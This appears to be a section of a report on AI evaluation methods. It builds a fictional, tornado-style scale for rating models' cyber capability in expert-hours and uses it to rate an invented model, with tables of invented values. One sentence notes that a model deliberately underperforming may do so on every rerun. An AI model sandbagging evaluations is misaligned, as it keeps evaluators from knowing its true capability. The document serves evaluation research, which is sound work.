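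METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that field evidence can be very informative but hard to share. METR had far more internal information than in its tests of single models, and it now refers readers to this assessment for its broader view of research automation. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that its release could help competitors. METR also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the published conclusions, which is a serious drawback in an assessment meant to serve as a check on everyone else.

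### Testing the same model again

A good reply to these concerns is that evaluators can run the same AI model as often as they like, under conditions they choose, before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas nobody can send a tornado down the same street again with stronger houses.

AI evaluators can repeat a test and vary its conditions. In its test on virus shells, Anthropic ran each model eight times in each of five conditions, which differed in the data and tools available. Averaging eight runs reduces random variation by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and comparing the conditions shows how much each resource matters. Meteorologists can't rerun the Enderlin tornado to see what it would have done to a properly anchored farmhouse. Evaluators can also give an old model a new test, as Anthropic did when it updated the virology questions, whereas nobody can survey the tornadoes of 1975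 again with today's methods.

Because a model can be tested repeatedly, evaluators can measure several of these errors directly. They can estimate the effect of the setup by changing it, and check for leaked answers by testing the model on new questions of similar difficulty. However, rerunning a saturated test won't raise its ceiling, and a model that deliberately does badly may do so every time. Trials with people are also harder to repeat, because participants are no longer novices after the first trial.

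The model must also be the same version. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's biology experts mostly worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards. Only the developer has every version and can test each for as long as it likes, so an outside evaluator with ten business days can make much less use of AI's main advantage over weather.

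## A worked example: an indicator-based scale for AI cyber capability

To rate AI models the way surveyors rate tornadoes, evaluators would need a unit, a list of indicators, and a table that converts test results into that unit. The small scale below has all three for cyber capability. It illustrates the method and doesn't measure any real model's capability. The model it rates is fictional, and all the numbers are invented except those credited to a named organisation.

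### Hours as the unit

The scale measures the hours a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks the model completes reliably. "Skilled" means having three to ten years of professional experience in computer security, and "reliably" means at least 80% of the time. This is a kind of time horizon, so nobody knows whether each doubling of the hours is an equal gain in ability, but it gives different tests a common unit.

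The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, already uses a very similar measure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

The definition has to include the success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 50% in a study with ten security professionals. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could solve tasks that take experts about three hours. On METR's success curve with a slope of 1, the same models would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take experts about 45 minutes.

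The invented tiers are:

| Tier | Hours | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 8 | Less than a working day |
| 2 | 8 to 40 | Up to a working week |
| 3 | 40 to 200 | Up to five weeks |
| 4 | 200 or more | Longer |

Each boundary is five times the one before, so tiers 2 and 3 are equally wide on a logarithmic axis. Strict safeguards start at tier 3. The tiers are wide because the evidence is rough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise figures when there is little historical data.

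### Four indicators

The first indicator is a set of self-contained security exercises. The second is a search for software flaws, like those defenders do to find and fix them. The third is a simulated company network that the model tries to take over, and the fourth is a similar network with people defending it. An imagined panel of six experts has given each degree an expected, lower and upper value.

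| Indicator | Degree | Expected (invented hours) | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 1. Solves most apprentice-level tasks | 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| | 2. Solves most practitioner-level tasks | 8 | 6.4 | 10 |
| | 3. Solves most expert-level tasks | 25 | 20 | 31 |
| Flaw-finding | 1. Explains a flaw that testers point out | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| | 2. Finds a known flaw in an ordinary program | 12 | 4 | 36 |
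| | 3. Finds an unknown flaw in an ordinary program | 45 | 15 | 135 |
| | 4. Finds an unknown flaw in a hardened program | 150 | 50 | 450 |
| Simulated network | 1. Moves from the first computer to a second | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| | 2. Gets halfway through a weakly defended network | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| | 3. Completes a weakly defended network | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| | 4. Completes a well-secured network | 100 | 50 | 200 |
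| Defended network | 1. Gets in before defenders remove it | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| | 2. Gets halfway despite the defenders | 50 | 17 | 150 |
| | 3. Completes the network despite the defenders | 200 | 67 | 600 |

The exercises have narrow bounds because testers can time people on them, while the bounds for finding flaws are wide because a person may search for weeks or find one by luck in an afternoon.

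The organisers have to average the panel's estimates on the logarithmic axis too. Suppose the six experts' best estimates for the third degree of flaw-finding were 15, 30, 45, 45, 68 and 135 hours. Their ordinary average is 56 hours, because the highest guess pulls it up. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 45 hours.

AISI's real tests closely resemble the first and third indicators. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 exercises at four levels. Eighteen are for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. AISI also runs simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has nine steps, each with its own difficulty level, much like degrees of damage.

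But AISI's levels describe the experience a task requires, and AISI estimates the time for each task separately. A task can require ten years' experience and still take an hour. The invented table relies on the assumption that tasks requiring more experience also take longer, which a real panel would have to check. AISI also has no table for converting progress through a range into hours on the same scale as the exercises. It bases its time horizons on the exercises alone because it has too few ranges.

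The fourth indicator would fill a gap left by AISI's ranges, which as of July 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Developers' own tests are further from the EF pattern, but developers separate evidence that counts toward a rating from other evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section for evaluations that inform the Critical cyber assessment and another for "additional informational assessments".

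### Normal conditions

The scale uses a normal test as its counterpart to the EF scale's normal house. The model gets a standard set of security tools, five attempts at each task, and 24 hours and 50 million tokens per attempt. Testers switch off the model's safeguards and give it no hints. To reach a degree, the model must succeed in at least four of the five attempts.

Five attempts aren't many. A model with a true success rate of 60% would still succeed at least four times out of five with probability

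5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 34%.

A real scale would therefore need several tasks for each degree, or more attempts near a boundary.

AISI's normal conditions are much tighter. For its time horizons, it allows 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and helps it organise its work). AISI accepts that this setup understates what models can do. Without the token limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. In its ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks models would probably do better with more. These limits make sense for comparing models, but the results are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

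The scaffold also affects results. AISI spent two weeks improving one and raised a leading model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it had needed with an unimproved one.

Small departures from normal conditions justify moving an estimate within its bounds. A hint from the testers or a public report of a very similar flaw lowers the estimate, while a missing tool or an unusually obscure target raises it. In this example, each small departure moves the estimate a fifth of the way to the bound on the logarithmic axis. A large departure, such as a much smaller token budget, makes the result only a minimum, because nobody knows how much further the model would have got.

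### Rating a fictional model

Heron is a fictional model with the following invented results.

| Indicator | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Solved 98% of expert-level tasks | At least 20 hours |
| Flaw-finding | Found an unknown flaw in an ordinary program, after a hint | 36 hours, between 15 and 135 |
| Simulated network | Got halfway with a tenth of the normal tokens | At least 6 hours |
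| Defended network | Not run | Nothing |

Heron reached the top degree on the exercises, so its result counts only as a minimum. The cautious minimum is that degree's lower bound, 20 hours. AISI's real exercises reached their ceiling in the spring of 2026. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit.

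For flaw-finding, the expected value is 45 hours. The testers had told Heron which part of the program to examine, and a person with that hint would have finished sooner. The rater therefore moves the estimate a fifth of the way toward the lower bound:

45 × (15/45)^(1/5) ≈ 36 hours.

The network result is hard to interpret. Heron stopped halfway, but it may have run out of tokens. Stopping halfway would be ambiguous even with a full budget because, as AISI points out, how far a model gets in a range doesn't by itself show whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

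### Combining the results

The rater sets Heron's lower limit at 20 hours, the highest of the minimums from the exercises (20), flaw-finding (15) and the network (6). Only flaw-finding provides an upper limit, which is 135 hours. The best estimate stays at 36 hours because nothing else contradicts it, so Heron's rating is 36 hours, with a range of 20 to 135.

The range covers about 2.8 doublings. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, so at that pace the range represents about 13 months of progress. The upper limit depends entirely on one of Heron's three tests. Users of the Fujita scale wanted to avoid this kind of dependence when they insisted that no tornado's rating be based on a single building.

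Averaging the results would be worse, because passing an easy test would lower Heron's rating. The exercises have an expected value of 25 hours, and averaging that with 36 on the logarithmic axis gives √(25 × 36) = 30 hours.

Ignoring the weak conditions would distort the rating more. If the rater treated the network result as a normal one, it would imply 6 to 24 hours. Combined with the other results, that would leave a range of only 20 to 24 hours. Heron would appear precisely measured and safely inside tier 2 only because someone had limited tokens to save money.

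When two tests both give proper intervals, the rater has to decide what the rating is for. If Heron had taken the network test under normal conditions and completed the weakly defended network, the result would have been 30 hours, with an upper limit of 60. The rater could average the 30 with the 36 and lower the upper limit to 60. But Heron might be better at finding flaws than at taking over networks, in which case the network result doesn't put an upper limit on its flaw-finding ability.

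The EF scale's rule of using the highest-rated indicator suits a model whose users can do the rest of an attack themselves. If the worry is that the model will carry out a whole attack alone, its weakest necessary skill matters more. A scale should specify which rule it uses before anyone sees the results.

### Choosing a tier

Evaluators could rate Heron tier 2, based on the best estimate of 36 hours, or tier 3, based on the upper limit of 135 hours. They could also leave it unrated until someone runs the missing test and repeats the weak one.

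| Rule | Heron's tier | Cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 2 | A dangerous model gets ordinary safeguards |
| Upper bound | 3 | Strict safeguards obstruct legitimate users |
| Unrated | None yet | A useful model waits for tests it didn't need |

Rating a model too high can needlessly hinder legitimate users. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it warned that the model's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That could slow or stop a user's task, even one unrelated to security. Some defenders would also have to wait for a tool that could help them fix their systems, because OpenAI planned to expand defensive access only after an initial period with testers.

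A little arithmetic shows when each rule makes sense. Let p be the probability that the model belongs in tier 3 or above, U the cost of rating it too low and O the cost of rating it too high. Strict safeguards have the lower expected cost when pU > (1 − p)O, or

p > O / (O + U).

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%, which is roughly equivalent to following the best estimate. If rating too low is 20 times as harmful as rating too high, the cut-off falls to 1/21, or about 5%. The upper-bound rule approximates such a low cut-off.

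Suppose p is 45% for Heron and O is 1 unit. Ordinary safeguards then have an expected loss of 0.45 × 20 = 9 units, compared with 0.55 units for strict ones. Delaying the release for a conclusive test would be worthwhile only if the loss from the delay were less than 0.55 units. If testing is slow, releasing Heron with strict safeguards and continuing to test would be better.

Readers may also take "unrated" to mean "safe". The best policy is probably to publish the estimate and its range, mark the test as missing, and base safeguards on the upper bound until it is run. Readers could then tell a model that had shown a tier 3 ability from one that nobody had tested well enough. OpenAI drew the same distinction with its "cannot rule out" wording for Astra in August.

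### Does the tier survive small changes?

Heron's best estimate of 36 hours is below the 40-hour threshold for strict safeguards, but any of three changes would put it in tier 3. The threshold could be 35 hours, which is also a normal working week in some countries. Without the adjustment for the hint, the estimate would be 45 hours. If the organisers used the ordinary average of the panel's figures, which is 56 hours instead of 45, the same adjustment would give about 43 hours.

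The upper-bound rule is steadier here. It keeps Heron in tier 3 for any threshold up to 135 hours. But it is more sensitive to a rater who chooses a different degree for flaw-finding:

| Degree chosen | Best estimate | Range | Tier by best estimate | Tier by upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 to 36 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 36 | 20 to 135 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 120 | 50 to 450 | 3 | 4 |

In the first row, flaw-finding alone would give about 10 hours, but the exercises already set a minimum of 20, so the rater uses 20.

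Two raters could plausibly differ by one degree. One may count a flaw as unknown, while the other finds that someone had already reported part of it. They may also disagree about whether a program is hardened, a question that came up with the first browser build Astra attacked. Tornado raters typically differ by about one category when rating the same damage, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators would do better.

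More tests would help, as long as they set proper upper limits. A second interval that ended below 40 hours would be good evidence for tier 2, even if raters disagreed by a degree about the first. Another set of exercises that Heron passed easily would not lower the upper bound.

### When the tests wear out

Harder tests may not stay useful for long. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest range yet, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

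Success rates on Zero Energy clearly separate the two new models from the old one, but not from each other. The new models do differ in speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator could use these figures to add degrees above "completes the network", much as engineers can use the distance a rail car was thrown to rate a tornado that destroyed every house. But the figures measure efficiency, and someone would have to work out what they imply about harder targets. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration, so a rater would need to know whether it had made the network easier.

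Suppose evaluators replace the invented scale's tests with harder ones, and a new panel sets the values. To keep past ratings comparable, the evaluators rate five older models under both versions.

| Model | Old version (invented hours) | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 10 |
| E | 16 | 24 |

With x as the old rating and y as the new one, the best straight line through the logarithms is

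log₂ y = 0.92 + 0.89 log₂ x,

with an R² of 0.97. The evaluators then convert the thresholds, as the Texas Tech team converted Fujita's. The boundary at 8 hours becomes 12, and the one at 40 becomes about 50. Heron's 36 hours becomes 46, so it stays in tier 2. If the evaluators had left the boundary at 40, Heron would have moved to tier 3 without changing at all.

The link also preserves the old version's mistakes. If the rater was wrong to lower Heron's estimate because of the hint, Heron stays in the wrong tier. If the new panel's hours are more accurate, strict safeguards now start at 50 hours of work, even though whoever set the threshold at a working week presumably meant 40.

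The link keeps tiers the same only on average. Model D was just inside tier 2 on the old version, but its new rating of 10 hours is below the converted boundary of 12, so it drops to tier 1. The converted boundary of 50 hours matters most but is the least certain, because none of the five models had an old rating above 16 hours and the boundary had to be extrapolated. Models at the old version's ceiling can't supply the missing data, because their old ratings are only minimums.

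Evaluators can avoid some of this by retesting Heron, if its developer still makes it available. They can also keep some old tasks in the new version. AISI compared open-weight models with earlier ones on 70 of its 96 exercises, so that every model faced the same tasks. It then checked the result with all 96 exercises and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same earlier models.

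A scale's designers can also add indicators one at a time. Texas Tech University's Wind Science and Engineering Center intended the EF scale to grow this way, and suggested crops, silos and irrigation equipment as indicators for open country. On the invented scale, evaluators could add a harder network without changing the other entries. Old ratings would need no conversion, but a model that had not been tested on the new network would have no result for it.
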